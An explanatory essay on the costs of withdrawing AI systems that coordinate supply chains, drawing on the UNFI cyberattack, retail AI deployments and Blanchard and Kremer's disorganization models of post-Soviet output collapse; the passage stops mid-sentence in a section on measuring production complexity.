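# The cost of withdrawing AI systems that coordinate economic activity

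## What withdrawal means and what it can cost

Companies use artificial intelligence to forecast demand, place orders, route goods and allocate capacity. A coordinating AI system is one whose outputs decide or strongly shape who supplies what to whom, when and by what route. Withdrawal means removing such a system from use, whether for an afternoon or permanently, and includes going back to an older version. A company might withdraw a system after finding it unsafe, a regulator might order the withdrawal, or the provider might go out of business. The users then lose what the system did for them. They may lose a good deal more while they replace it, and that further loss is much harder to estimate.

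Suppose a grocery distributor buys from a few thousand suppliers and delivers to several hundred supermarkets. Its AI system forecasts what each store will sell, orders the stock and assigns the trucks. On a Monday morning, the company switches it off. Most of the day's work continues because the trucks are already loaded, suppliers are delivering against last week's orders, and warehouse crews already have their lists. But the system's new decisions stop coming, so nobody has a forecast for Wednesday, purchase orders for the coming days or a truck plan for tomorrow. Buyers copy last week's orders instead, and dispatchers reuse yesterday's routes.

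By the end of the week, the copying causes problems with milk, bread and produce, which keep only for days. Some stores run out while others throw food away. Buyers need far longer for each order, so they deal with the fast-selling products and leave the rest. Tinned goods and detergent are hardly affected because the warehouse holds weeks of stock. After a month those need reordering too, and deliveries depend on what has replaced the system. If the older ordering software is still installed and people remember how to run it, deliveries may be close to normal, though they require more labour and stock. If not, the company is still improvising, and some of its supermarkets have found another distributor.

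United Natural Foods (UNFI), which supplies Whole Foods and other American grocers, went through something like this in June 2025, when a cyberattack took down its electronic ordering, invoicing and other systems. Grocery Dive reported that the company detected the intrusion on 5 June and fell back on manual processes. A photograph in Fortune (2025) shows empty shelves at a Whole Foods in New York on 10 June. UNFI (2025) announced on 13 June that the vast majority of its distribution centres were shipping and receiving again, with manual workarounds where necessary, and on 26 June that electronic ordering and invoicing were back. Deliveries took about six weeks to return to or near their old level, with some variation between warehouses, according to Progressive Grocer's *UNFI Revises Fiscal 2025 Outlook Following Cyberattack*.

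UNFI estimated that the cyberattack reduced sales by up to $400 million and adjusted operating earnings by $40 million to $50 million, according to Modern Distribution Management's *UNFI Says Cyberattack Cost is up to $400M in Sales*. Extra labour, spoilage and inefficient manual work cost about $20 million. Withdrawing an AI planner would be less disruptive in one respect, because a distributor could still take orders electronically. But a permanent withdrawal would be harder to recover from, because the company would have to build or buy a replacement, whereas UNFI got its own systems back.

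### What the system decided, and how much of it goes

Some systems only advise. *Rethinking Supply Chain Planning* (2025) describes an assistant built on a language model (software trained on text that can read and write it) that drafts restocking plans for human planners. The paper reports that, in real use, the assistant cut the weekly time for data processing and analysis by about 40 percent and raised stock availability by 2 to 3 percent. Without it, the planners would still know how to make a plan, but they would need about two-thirds more time for that processing and analysis.

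Other systems make decisions themselves, within limits that people set. In September 2025 JD.com, China's largest e-commerce platform by revenue, let a machine-learning model manage the stock of some of its meat snacks, cakes and egg snacks. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ORPR*, compared the model with the company's existing algorithm on 331 products for a month. The cost of holding stock fell by about 30 percent, goods turned over 5.27 days sooner, and the in-stock rate rose by 2.29 percent. JD.com could presumably have ended the trial in an afternoon, because the older algorithm was still running.

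The line between advising and deciding can blur in practice. In *Flowr*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) describe a set of AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps with little prompting) that they built for a supermarket chain. The agents forecast demand, choose suppliers and prepare purchase orders, but a manager must approve each order before it goes out, so formally the agents advise. If managers come to approve nearly everything without looking, switching the agents off will remove the system that was in effect making the decisions.

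Withdrawing an agent that deals with other firms' agents changes the bargain for both sides. Walmart already uses negotiating agents from Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, 2026). *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports on 9,840 negotiations between language models, in which a buyer who knew the likely demand bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who did not. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle tier and zero for the strongest models. A firm that returns from a strong model to an old, weak one might therefore keep trading and lose money on the trades. The experiment left out the approval rules and profit checks that normally surround such agents, so these rates describe the models without those safeguards. The results are also a reason to keep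 the checks independent of the model.

The effect of a withdrawal also depends on how much is withdrawn at once. If the distributor withdraws one model, it may be able to load the previous version from the same provider and keep the same data connections and staff. If it loses the provider, for example through a bankruptcy or a court order, it needs a competitor's product, and the provider's other customers will be looking for one in the same week. A replacement may also behave differently. When Liang and Xu set models to bargain against copies of themselves, buyers captured on average 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. Changing provider can therefore shift money between a distributor and its suppliers even if deliveries are unaffected.

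Withdrawing a whole class of systems is the hardest case. Suppose regulators found a flaw common to all language-model purchasing agents and ordered every firm to stop using them. Firms could not switch to a competitor's product, and the suppliers and rival distributors who could have helped a single firm would have the same problem themselves. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) offers a theory that suggests how much firms could have to rebuild. If each of *n* participants has to connect separately to every other, the number of links grows roughly with *n*²; if agents let everyone connect through one shared protocol, it grows only with *n*. For a hundred firms, that is 100 connections instead of as many as 4,950. If the agents that make the shared protocol work were withdrawn, firms would have to restore by hand whichever direct links they need. Real firms trade with a small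 fraction of all possible partners, so 4,950 is an upper limit, and the theory has not yet been tested against data. Klein and Wieczorek also founded a company that builds such infrastructure.

### Two costs, and a dip below the old level

Without the AI system, the distributor could sustain fewer daily deliveries than with it, even after staff, software and suppliers had settled into another way of working. On the day of the withdrawal, deliveries fall below that lower level, and they take weeks or months to climb back to it.

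The gap between the two lines is the forgone benefit, the lasting gain that the company gives up for as long as the system stays off. The area between the lower line and the dip beneath it is the disruption cost, the output lost while the company rebuilds its coordination. In symbols, let *A* be daily output with the system, *B* the output sustainable without it, *y(t)* actual output on day *t*, and *T* the day on which recovery is complete. For a withdrawal that lasts *L* days, with *L* at least as long as *T*:

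forgone benefit = (*A* − *B*) × *L*

disruption cost = the sum of *B* − *y(t)* over the days from 0 to *T*

A hypothetical example shows how the disruption cost and the forgone benefit differ. Suppose the distributor delivers 104 truckloads a day with the system and could sustain 100 without it. After the withdrawal, deliveries drop to 80 a day and recover to 100 in a straight line over 30 days. The disruption cost is half of 20 times 30, or 300 truckloads. The forgone benefit is 4 truckloads a day, so it takes 75 days to reach the same total. Disruption therefore accounts for most of the loss in a withdrawal of a month or two, but in a permanent one the forgone benefit eventually exceeds it. Preparation can reduce the initial drop in deliveries, but the forgone benefit keeps growing for as long as the distributor does without the system.

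The distinction is also a reason not to judge the risk of withdrawal by the size of the gain. Withdrawal can leave output lower than it was before anyone adopted AI, because adoption changes the company as well as its output. The gains in availability at JD.com and in *Rethinking Supply Chain Planning* were only 2 or 3 percent, but the loss from a withdrawal could be larger.

When a business withdraws an AI system, its old way of working may no longer exist. In 2023, UNFI announced a new planning platform from the software company RELEX Solutions that would "consolidate, and ultimately replace, multiple buying systems". Once that replacement is complete, buyers cannot go back to the earlier tools. Among American businesses that use AI, 16.1 percent had replaced existing software or equipment with it in the previous six months, and 10.1 percent had replaced an employee's task, according to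 the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

Lower inventory is another reason. A model that forecasts well lets a company hold less stock, which accounted for much of the saving at JD.com. Without the model, the company can at best predict demand as well as it did before, and it has less inventory to absorb mistakes. It can rebuild that inventory only by ordering more than it sells for a while, at a time when its ordering decisions are least reliable.

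*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes an extreme case in which AI has replaced human-made machines with factories and equipment that people can neither operate nor maintain. If the AI stopped, people would have to rebuild their capital with their own labour, possibly from a primitive level. No present-day warehouse is like that, but the scenario isolates the mechanism, because output collapses even though all the machines are still standing.

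The depth of the dip depends largely on the fallback, meaning whatever takes over when the system is withdrawn: an older model, simpler software, another supplier or people working by hand. Dependence is how much worse off a user would be without the system, given the current fallback. Two distributors can gain equally from the same software but depend on it to very different degrees if one still runs its old ordering program every Friday and the other has deleted its copy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that the cost of pressing the off switch will keep growing as AI spreads through infrastructure and markets, much as a country cannot shut off its power grid without immense cost. That prediction assumes that fallbacks lapse as use grows. They often may, but companies choose whether to keep them, and letting them lapse usually saves money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*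 (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the related point that delegation alone does not take control away from people, who may keep both their decision rights and their options for replacing the system. But a distributor can also lose those options while keeping its decision rights.

### How far AI runs logistics now

Companies were using software to make ordering decisions long before the current wave of AI. A classic stock rule, which Zhao and colleagues trace to work from 1960, uses two numbers. When stock falls to the lower one, the company orders enough to bring it up to the higher one. Many firms now forecast demand first and feed the forecast into a rule of this kind. Newer learned models calculate an order quantity directly from sales data, and language-model agents can also read and answer a supplier's email. If the software is withdrawn, a clerk with a spreadsheet can still apply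 the two-number rule, but nobody can work through JD.com's model by hand, because it has a few million numerical settings.

Agents with hand-written rules have existed in supply chain research since the early 2000s. According to *Helicase* (2026), they largely stalled in industry because they were expensive to build, scaled badly, coordinated poorly and could not handle anything their rules didn't cover. Language models ease all of these problems, which is why the idea of using agents has come back.

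Official surveys suggest that the newer systems are spreading quickly in offices and slowly in warehouses. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8 percent of American businesses were using AI in early May 2026. The share was 37 percent among firms with at least 250 employees and about 14 percent in retail. In the European Union, 20 percent of enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier, according to Eurostat figures cited in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

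Most business use of AI has little to do with moving goods. Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, explains that until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent did. When it began asking about use in any business function, the share doubled, but in transportation it was still under 10 percent. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that firms with AI were most likely to use it in sales and marketing, and least likely in functions such as distribution, production and sourcing. Only about one in ten of the businesses contacted responded, though this still produced some 117,000 responses. Wholesale trade, the distributor's sector, is also below the national average for AI use, according to Modern Distribution Management's *Census*, and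 the publication's research found that most distributors were still exploring AI or running pilots.

Counting firms has a weakness, however, because a distributor that supplies thousands of stores and a corner shop each count as one business in the survey. The distributor UNFI began installing its planning platform in 2023 and was adding roughly a dozen distribution centres in March 2026, Supply Chain Dive reported. By June the platform was running in all of UNFI's distribution centres, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Expands AI Across Distribution Network as Productivity Gains Accelerate* (2026). UNFI's chief executive credits it with better stock management and better fill rates (the share of ordered goods that customers actually receive), Digital Commerce 360 reported. The company also introduced warehouse automation and new management methods over the same years, so the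 software's contribution is hard to isolate. Still, a single decision to withdraw the platform would now affect every warehouse in the network.

UNFI is probably ahead of most firms in its use of AI. Bandara and colleagues write that in most large retailers, people still do most of the deciding and coordinating, while AI handles separate jobs such as demand prediction or pricing. They had a reason to stress this gap because they were presenting their own product to fill it, but the surveys also suggest it exists. For most firms in 2026, then, withdrawal would mean losing one tool among several.

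### Why central planning is the comparison

No country has yet withdrawn an AI system on which much of its economy relied, and few AI services have been suspended so far. The largest case in which a coordinator of production disappeared is the end of central planning in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union around 1990. Planning offices had told factories what to make, where to get their materials and whom to supply. When the instructions stopped, output fell steeply even though the factories, machines and workers were still there. The case also makes it unusually easy to separate the cost of disruption from the loss of lasting benefits. Few economists believe that planning outperforms markets in the long run, so these countries gave up little or no lasting benefit when they abandoned it, and their losses in the first years look much more like disruption. However, the planners also set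 prices and controlled investment, and in several countries the state itself was breaking up at the same time, so some of the fall had causes that withdrawing software would not reproduce.

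## Why removing a coordinator can make output collapse: the theory

Output fell sharply after central planning ended. Roland (2001) recalls in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics* that neither economists at large nor specialists in economic systems predicted this. Planners had fixed prices and trade in ways that kept output far below what their workers and machines allowed, so removing the planners should have raised output or, at worst, left it flat for a while. Textbook supply and demand can explain why output would respond weakly to free prices, but not why it would fall.

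Early debate centred on whether output had fallen because governments fought inflation too harshly and squeezed spending. Then Russia freed its prices, failed to stabilize its economy and lost output anyway, so some economists turned to monopoly as an explanation. Once firms along a supply chain can set their own prices, each can add a markup to a cost that already includes the markups of the firms before it. The final price rises, customers buy less and the whole chain produces less, an effect economists call double marginalization. Ickes (2003) reasonably objects in *Lecture Note on Disorganization* that monopolists raise prices by holding output back, whereas these firms were piling up goods they could not sell. Still, in 2001 Roland counted monopoly as one of two explanations that nobody had refuted.

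In *Disorganization*, Blanchard and Kremer (1997) use the title term for the breakdown of production links when a coordinator disappears before substitutes exist. If they are right, the damage from removing a coordinator depends on how firms deal with one another afterwards, and removing even a bad coordinator can reduce output.

The explanation starts from specificity, the degree to which two trading partners gain more from each other than from their next best alternatives. Suppose a plant makes axles that fit only one model of tractor. A batch is worth 100 to the tractor works and 10 as scrap, and the works has no other source of axles. The two firms gain 90 by trading, but there is no market price to determine how they divide it. If the batch cost 50 to make, the works can wait until the axles are finished and then offer 20. The plant will accept, because scrapping them would bring in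 only 10. If the plant expects this, it won't make the axles, and both firms lose. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Planned economies were full of such pairs. They had fewer firms in each industry than Western countries, and for many inputs a factory had, or knew of, only one supplier. This did little harm while planners could order the supplier to deliver. Once they no longer could, firms struggled even to find an alternative. Ickes reports that the director of a firm in Voronezh, interviewed in 1994, had searched all of Russia for months for a supplier of one input before learning from a conversation at a party that there was one across the street.

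### A chain of firms that bargain one by one

Blanchard and Kremer model a raw material that passes through a chain of firms, each of which does one step of the work. The finished good sells for 1, and half-finished goods are worth nothing outside the chain. Only the supplier of the raw material could sell elsewhere, for *c*. Each firm knows only the partners that the planners assigned to it. Firms can trade goods for cash on the spot, but nobody can enforce a promise about future deliveries, so each firm has to buy its input and do its work before it bargains with the next firm. Buyer and seller split the gain from each trade equally.

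In a hypothetical tractor supply chain, a foundry buys steel from a mill and sells a casting to a machining plant, which sells a finished part to a gearbox maker. The gearbox maker supplies a drivetrain plant, and the drivetrain plant supplies the tractor works, which sells the tractor for 1. Solving the model starts with the last bargain, between the drivetrain plant and the tractor works. The drivetrain is worth nothing elsewhere, so the two firms split the 1 evenly and the drivetrain plant receives 0.5. The gearbox maker and the drivetrain plant both know this when they bargain, so they have only 0.5 to split. Every earlier bargain halves the amount again.

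| Seller | Buyer | Amount to split | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivetrain plant | Tractor works | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gearbox maker | Drivetrain plant | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Machining plant | Gearbox maker | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Foundry | Machining plant | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

The foundry gets 0.0625 for its casting, so it cannot pay the mill more than that for steel. If an exporter offers the mill 0.07, the mill takes it and nobody makes the tractor, so the economy gets 0.07 for the steel instead of a tractor worth 1.

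If the chain has *n* such sales, the first processor receives (1/2)^*n*, and production stops once *c* exceeds that amount, which is 0.25 for two sales and about 0.001 for ten. Output should therefore fall most for goods with complex production, a prediction that Blanchard and Kremer then tested.

All the processors lose when the mill defects, and the tractor works loses most. It could pay 0.1 for the steel and still be much better off. But it has no dealings with the mill, and the firms in between cannot hold it to a promise to pay more once the drivetrain is finished. If all the firms could sign an enforceable contract before work began, they would make the tractor whenever *c* was below 1.

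The argument doesn't require an equal split. If sellers took 70 percent of every bargain, the foundry would still end up with only 0.24. The argument depends more on the assumption that processing makes the material less valuable to outsiders, as when steel that many factories could use becomes a casting that fits one tractor. Blanchard and Kremer note that if every firm could sell its half-finished product elsewhere for at least *c*, and for more at each later stage, the chain would keep running whenever that was efficient.

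Under planning, the mill had to ship its steel whatever anyone else offered. Output collapses only if the mill is no longer compelled to deliver and has an outside offer, though even a poor offer is enough. Blanchard and Kremer think this may also be why Soviet economic performance worsened before the transition officially began, since planners were already losing the power to compel deliveries.

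Ickes adds a variant in which the state used to cover losses wherever they arose in a chain of firms. When it stops, firms that are doing well have to cover the losses of those that are doing badly, so a firm that expects to cover most of the losses has a reason to leave. A firm with poor prospects elsewhere will stay, because it may need the help itself.

### One price for many suppliers

Production can also fail because a buyer does not know what its suppliers could earn elsewhere. In Blanchard and Kremer's second model, a state factory needs *n* inputs, each from a different supplier. It makes *n* units worth 1 each if it gets every input, and nothing otherwise. Each supplier has another use for its input, and only that supplier knows what the other use is worth. That value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *m*. The factory offers every supplier the same take-it-or-leave-it price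 *p*.

A supplier accepts if its outside value is below *p*, which has probability *p*/*m*. All *n* accept with probability (*p*/*m*)^*n*, and the factory then earns 1 − *p* on each of its *n* units. Its expected profit is

(*p*/*m*)^*n* × *n*(1 − *p*)

A higher price makes it likelier that everyone delivers but leaves less profit when they do. Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives *n*(1 − *p*) = *p*, so the best price is

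*p* = *n*/(*n* + 1)

If *m* is lower than this, the factory pays only *m*, which is enough to secure every input.

For four suppliers the formula gives 0.8. While outside uses are worth less than that, everyone delivers and output is at its full level. Now let *m* rise to 1. Each input is still worth at least as much in the factory as anywhere else, so all four suppliers ought to deliver. But each accepts 0.8 with a probability of only 80 percent, and the chance that all four accept is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. The rest of the time the factory stands idle and the suppliers turn to their outside uses, which are then worth about 0.57 each on average. Expected output per input is

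0.41 × 1 + 0.59 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

which is a quarter below the efficient level. The factory could guarantee delivery by offering 1, but it would then make no profit.

Outside opportunities have to improve a great deal before total output returns to its old level, which happens when *m* is about 2. The fall is steeper with more suppliers. When *m* is 1.1, total output per input in the model is 0.72 with four suppliers and 0.58 with twenty. In the limit of infinitely many suppliers, output drops by half as soon as *m* passes 1.

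Ickes explains that the factory cannot simply pay each supplier what it could earn elsewhere, because the factory cannot verify that figure and suppliers have every reason to exaggerate it. Asking suppliers to report their alternatives and basing payments on those reports does not solve the problem either. Blanchard and Kremer draw on work by George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite for this point. In a large group, a single supplier's report rarely decides whether the factory runs, so that supplier's payment cannot vary much with its report. As the number of suppliers grows, the probability of production goes to zero even under the best procedure.

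Production can fail even if the suppliers have no better offers. Blanchard and Kremer also reverse the model, so that suppliers have nowhere else to sell and name their own prices, while only the factory knows what its product is worth. If that value can be anywhere between 0 and 1 per unit, each supplier asks for *n*/(*n* + 1), and the factory produces with probability 1/(*n* + 1). With four suppliers, it stands idle 80 percent of the time, although production would always have been worthwhile. This version comes closest to showing the effect of losing a coordinator alone, since firms bargaining for themselves is all that reduces output. The same calculation applies to officials who each sell a permit that the factory needs.

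### Deciding before anyone else does

In Blanchard and Kremer's third model, a factory has *n* key workers, and if they all stay, each produces 1. If any leave, the factory hires replacements and output per worker drops to γ, say 0.2. Everyone's wage equals output per worker. Each worker has a private outside offer worth anything from 0 to *m*, and must accept or refuse it before learning what the others have done. Suppliers who get paid only if their customer produces and sells are in the same position, whereas a supplier in the single-price model can wait to see whether the factory runs and use its outside opportunity if it does not.

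A worker stays if the outside offer is below the wage that the factory can be expected to pay, which depends on how likely the others are to stay. They are all making the same calculation. If everyone uses the same cutoff *c\**, it has to satisfy

*c\** = γ + (1 − γ) × (*c\**/*m*)^(*n* − 1)

The last factor is the probability that all *n* − 1 colleagues stay, and it equals 1 when the cutoff is at least *m*.

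Blanchard and Kremer consider five workers with γ at 0.2. If the best possible outside offer is 0.3, everyone stays. If it is 1.1, someone almost certainly leaves, and output per worker is very close to 0.2. At 0.7 the model has two stable outcomes, or equilibria, in which no worker would gain by choosing differently. If workers expect their colleagues to stay, they can count on a wage of 1, so they stay as well. If they expect departures, they can count on only about 0.2, so most of them leave. The factory, workers and offers are the same in both outcomes, so the factory can fail solely because workers expect their colleagues to leave.

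The workers all prefer the outcome in which everyone stays, and they could reach it by talking and agreeing to stay. But the agreement can unravel if each suspects that some colleague might leave for no good reason, and in a large group even a small suspicion is enough.

Adding one participant can sharply reduce output. Blanchard and Kremer set *m* at 1.01, so that an outside offer exceeds the full factory wage only about 1 percent of the time. Expected output per worker falls from 0.92 with two workers to 0.21 with three.

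Suppose three workers each plan to stay unless they have an offer above 1. There is then a 98 percent chance that both of a worker's colleagues will stay, which lowers the expected wage to 0.98. Workers with offers between 0.98 and 1 therefore leave too. That makes staying less attractive again, so the cutoff falls to 0.96, then 0.92, 0.87 and 0.79, before settling near 0.25. If each worker depended on only one colleague, the cutoff would stop falling at 0.96.

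Blanchard and Kremer chose numbers at a tipping point, so the drop from 0.92 to 0.21 is not typical. With offers of up to 1.2, the same equations give 0.40 for two workers and 0.21 for three. Nearly all of the loss comes from workers having to decide without seeing what the others have done. If they could see this first, output per worker at *m* = 1.01 would be 0.98 with two workers and 0.97 with three.

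### When every firm looks for a new partner

*Transition and the output fall* (Roland and Verdier, 1999) models an economy in which firms can search for better partners. Once prices are free, many firms have a reason to search, but searching takes time. A firm also won't buy equipment suited to a particular partner until it has found one it expects to keep.

When all firms search at once, output can fall through three channels. Firms that leave old partners break working production links, and their own gains may not make up for what the other firms in the chain lose. Investment falls because firms put it off while they search. Their existing machines also wear out without being replaced. The broken links lower output at once and the worn-out machines lower it more slowly, so a long search can keep reducing what an economy is able to produce.

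The result depends on the need for lasting investment. Without it, Ickes explains, two badly matched firms could produce together now while still looking for better partners. Having many firms searching can make things worse, because some are weak and a new partner may be one of them.

Ickes finds the model interesting but doubts that it captures what happened, because early in the transition firms searched very little and kept the partners they knew, often avoiding hold-up that way. They struggled because customers would not pay prices that covered the new costs. This is a serious objection to the idea that mass searching caused output to fall. It also suggests that firms abandon or exploit old partners less readily than they do in Blanchard and Kremer's models.

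### What keeps production going

Western firms also depend on particular partners, and their production is, if anything, more complex. They avoid collapse partly because many goods trade in thick markets, with many buyers and sellers. A foundry that can sell to ten machining plants does not have to accept half of what one of them hopes to earn. Felli and Roberts (1999), in *Competition and Hold-ups*, show that competition for partners may solve the hold-up problem even when contracts cannot cover every eventuality. According to Blanchard and Kremer, transition brought no collapse where new firms could start quickly, as in retail trade. Opening the border to imports also helps. But in heavy industry, new suppliers take years to build, and until then a better outside offer mostly draws existing suppliers away.

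Enforceable contracts would have kept the tractor in production, but Russia was still building its legal system, and many firms owned so little of value that a court could hardly have punished them for breaking an agreement. Merging the whole chain into one company would remove the need to bargain, but this is difficult because a supplier may serve several chains, and the last firm left outside can demand a very high price for joining.

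Long-term relationships can partly substitute for contracts. A worker or supplier who can never return to a firm after leaving will hesitate to take an outside offer that may not last. This works only if both sides expect the relationship to continue. Nineteenth-century whalers had norms of cooperation that began to break down as their industry collapsed. Transition had a similar effect on state firms, since everyone expected many of them to close or change suppliers. A known closing date is especially damaging because nobody has a reason to cooperate on the last day, which removes the reason to cooperate on the day before, and so on back to the present. Blanchard and Kremer conclude that subsidies can keep a firm's suppliers from leaving only if the firm has some chance, however small, of surviving indefinitely.

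Cash can prevent a collapse caused by fear alone. Suppose the factory with five key workers promises each of them a wage of 1, whatever the others do. If no outside offer exceeds 1, they all stay, each produces 1, and the guarantee costs nothing. But workers would believe the promise only if the firm could afford to pay even if some of them left, and many state firms were close to bankruptcy. Foreign investors had the money to make such promises and to pay suppliers on delivery.

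A shortage of cash is not always harmful, however. Marin and Schnitzer (2000), in *Disorganization and Financial Collapse*, add limits on cash and credit to the disorganization model and find that these limits can ease hold-up. They also argue that barter helps when enforcing credit would cost too much, because the goods act as a kind of hostage. Cash shortages could help in some cases and harm in others if a lack of cash improves a customer's position in a single bargain but leaves a factory unable to reassure a whole group of workers or suppliers.

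The remaining safeguard is to keep some power to compel deliveries. In the single-price model, a government can restore full output by fining suppliers that fail to deliver, as long as outside uses are worth less than 1, and it can do this without knowing what each supplier could earn. If some outside uses are worth more than 1, a fine will sometimes block a better use of an input, but a modest fine can still raise total output.

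China kept this power through dual-track liberalization. A steel mill might have to deliver 80 tonnes to its usual customers at the planned price, but could sell anything beyond that at the market price. The tractor chain would still get its steel, and the market price of the extra tonnes would reflect how scarce steel had become. Roland argues that firms get the same price information as they would if the government freed all prices. Lau, Qian and Roland add in *Reform without Losers* that the old deliveries implicitly compensate people who would otherwise have lost from the reform. In Roland and Verdier's model, such gradual liberalization may prevent or reduce the fall in output.

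All of this depends on enforcement, because a mill that can sell its planned 80 tonnes to a higher bidder without penalty is in the same position as the mill with an export offer. Roland considered it an open question how a government could credibly enforce the old obligations and avoid raising a firm's quota whenever the firm did well. China's growth does not resolve these questions, because its industry was less complex and specialized, so it had less to lose from broken links between firms.

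In 1997, Blanchard and Kremer saw only a limited theoretical case for subsidizing old firms. It applies when new businesses are good enough to lure suppliers away but will take some time to become more productive than the old ones. Even then, they thought the benefit was probably outweighed by the taxes needed to fund the subsidies, the weaker pressure on firms to adapt and the political difficulty of ending the subsidies. A country still under central planning might be able to preserve some of its production networks during reform, but they thought it was probably too late for most of the former Soviet Union to rebuild its old networks.

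## How far output fell when central planning ended

By 1996, official gross domestic product (GDP) was less than half its 1989 level in ten of the fifteen former Soviet countries. Blanchard and Kremer set out to explain this fall. Official figures missed much of the unofficial business that sprang up in those years. Daniel Kaufmann and Aleksander Kaliberda, whom Blanchard and Kremer cite, tried to include it and still found that output in the former Soviet countries fell by 35 percent between 1989 and 1994.

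Output fell less in Central Europe and recovered sooner. *Decline and Growth in Transition Economies* (Iwasaki and Kumo, 2016) compiles official figures for 28 countries, setting output at the end of socialism to 100. The regional figures below are simple averages.

| Region or country | Years of decline | Output at the end of the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Central Europe and the Baltics | 3.3 | 73 |
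| Czech Republic | 3 | 87 |
| Poland | 2 | 82 |
| Latvia | 4 | 56 |
| South-Eastern Europe | 4.0 | 55 |
| Former Soviet Union without the Baltics | 4.5 | 54 |
| Uzbekistan | 4 | 83 |
| Russia | 5 | 63 |
| Ukraine | 8 | 45 |
| Georgia | 3 | 37 |

The table measures decline from 1989 for Central and Eastern Europe and from 1991 for the Soviet countries, so it omits the output the Soviet economy lost in its last two years. Aslund (2000), in *The Myth of Output Collapse after Communism*, estimates that the later start reduces the average Soviet republic's measured decline by about 5 percent of 1989 GDP. He thinks 1991 is the right starting year because the earlier decline happened under communism. But planners were already losing their power to compel deliveries before 1991, so some of that earlier decline may have resulted from the breakdown of planning.

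Across all 28 countries, output fell until the fifth year and then took another eleven years to regain its old level. If output had fallen by 40 percent, with both the fall and the recovery following straight lines, the total loss would have been about three years' worth of output at the old level. The former Soviet countries outside the Baltics did not regain their 1991 level until 2004, and Ukraine and Moldova had still not reached theirs in 2015.

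### How much of the fall was real

Aslund argues that much of the collapse was statistical. Under planning, ministers, managers and workers exaggerated production because their bonuses depended on it, which he thinks added about 5 percent to reported GDP. Firms under capitalism hid production to avoid tax, and statistical offices could not keep up with all the new businesses. For years, Hungary's totals left out firms with fewer than 50 employees. Some later revisions were large. In 1999, Lithuania's statisticians cut their estimate of the country's decline in output between 1989 and 1993 from 62.8 to 39.8 percent.

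Aslund relies on Kaufmann and Kaliberda's estimates of hidden output, which are based on electricity consumption. They assume that electricity use moves broadly in line with total production, so if it falls less than official GDP, the difference must be unrecorded output. They estimate that unofficial business made up 12 percent of the average former Soviet economy in 1989 and 36 percent in 1994. In East-Central Europe, its share rose only from 17 percent in 1989 to 19 percent in 1995. Including unofficial output reduces the estimated fall in production between 1989 and 1995 from 40 to 32 percent for the whole region, and from 54 to 36 percent for eight members of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), the association that most of the Soviet republics joined.

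That 36 percent is close to the 35 percent that Blanchard and Kremer quote, but both figures are based on the same authors' work, so they don't independently confirm each other. The method may also overstate hidden output. Aslund himself writes that factories everywhere used more energy per unit of output at first. A half-idle plant still needs heat and light, and the electricity method would count some of that energy use as production.

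Aslund also argues, more radically, that much of what planned economies produced was not worth producing. Soviet canneries, for example, turned excellent fish into preserves that were often inedible, and statisticians recorded the processing as value added. He estimates that such "value detraction" amounted to around 20 percent of GDP in most countries in the last year of communism. Russian light industry shrank by 84 percent between 1991 and 1996, and he would count part of that decline as an improvement.

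The fall in useful output depends on how much worthless production stopped. As a rough calculation, suppose a CIS economy's output, including unofficial business, fell from 100 to 64, and 20 of the original 100 was worthless. If all the worthless production stopped, useful output fell from 80 to 64, or by 20 percent. If half of it continued, useful output fell from 80 to 54, or by about a third, which is close to the uncorrected fall of 36 percent. Aslund notes that regulations and subsidies kept much of the worthless production going for a long time.

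His measure of the waste that disappeared is also questionable. He uses the decline in industry's share of GDP, so he counts any shrinkage of industry relative to the rest of the economy as waste removed. But disorganization would also shrink industry's share, because manufacturers depend on more suppliers than shops or farms do. The measure cannot distinguish a cannery that closed because nobody wanted its fish from a tractor factory that stopped because it couldn't get axles.

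Other parts of the fall clearly had nothing to do with broken supply links. Aslund estimates that the Soviet Union probably spent about a quarter of its GDP on the military, and Russia's reformers quickly cut this to about 3 percent. The tanks they stopped ordering count as lost output, even though the government chose to do without them. Aslund thinks deducting a further 10 percent of GDP would be justified for Russia, Belarus and Ukraine. In the example above, that would leave a fall from 70 to 64, or about 9 percent, although some of the closed arms plants would then count twice, once as defence and once as shrinking industry.

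The end of cheap Soviet energy also mattered. Moldova had been receiving implicit trade subsidies worth 16.1 percent of its GDP and Latvia 11.3 percent, while Russia had been providing subsidies worth 17.7 percent of its own GDP. When the subsidies stopped, Russia gained most of what the recipients lost, so their end helps explain why some countries did worse than others but explains much less of the region's overall fall in output.

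Even after these corrections, output fell in most countries. Aslund finds immediate growth in only a few, and his revisions still leave vast differences between successes and failures. For the CIS countries, an estimated loss of between a fifth and a third of useful output seems reasonable, though the lower figure holds only if nearly all the worthless production had stopped. A more precise estimate is unlikely. Dabrowski warns in the *Russian Journal of Economics* that figures for the first years of transition are often missing or incomplete, and are worst for the countries that reformed late, which also recorded some of the largest falls.

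### Complex goods fell furthest

A fall in total output could have many causes, but disorganization should reduce production most for goods that need many different inputs. Blanchard and Kremer tested this with data on 159 goods from Russia, Belarus, Moldova, Georgia, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Kyrgyzstan, Albania and Macedonia. Few countries reported every good, so the data contained about 310 observations, each giving the growth of one good's output in one country. They date the data to 1992–1994, starting a year earlier for Russia, but a note to their results gives 1990–1992 for the other countries.

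They measured complexity with a 1990 table of what each of about 100 Russian industries bought from the others. If φ*ᵢⱼ* is the share of input *j* in the production of industry *i*, then

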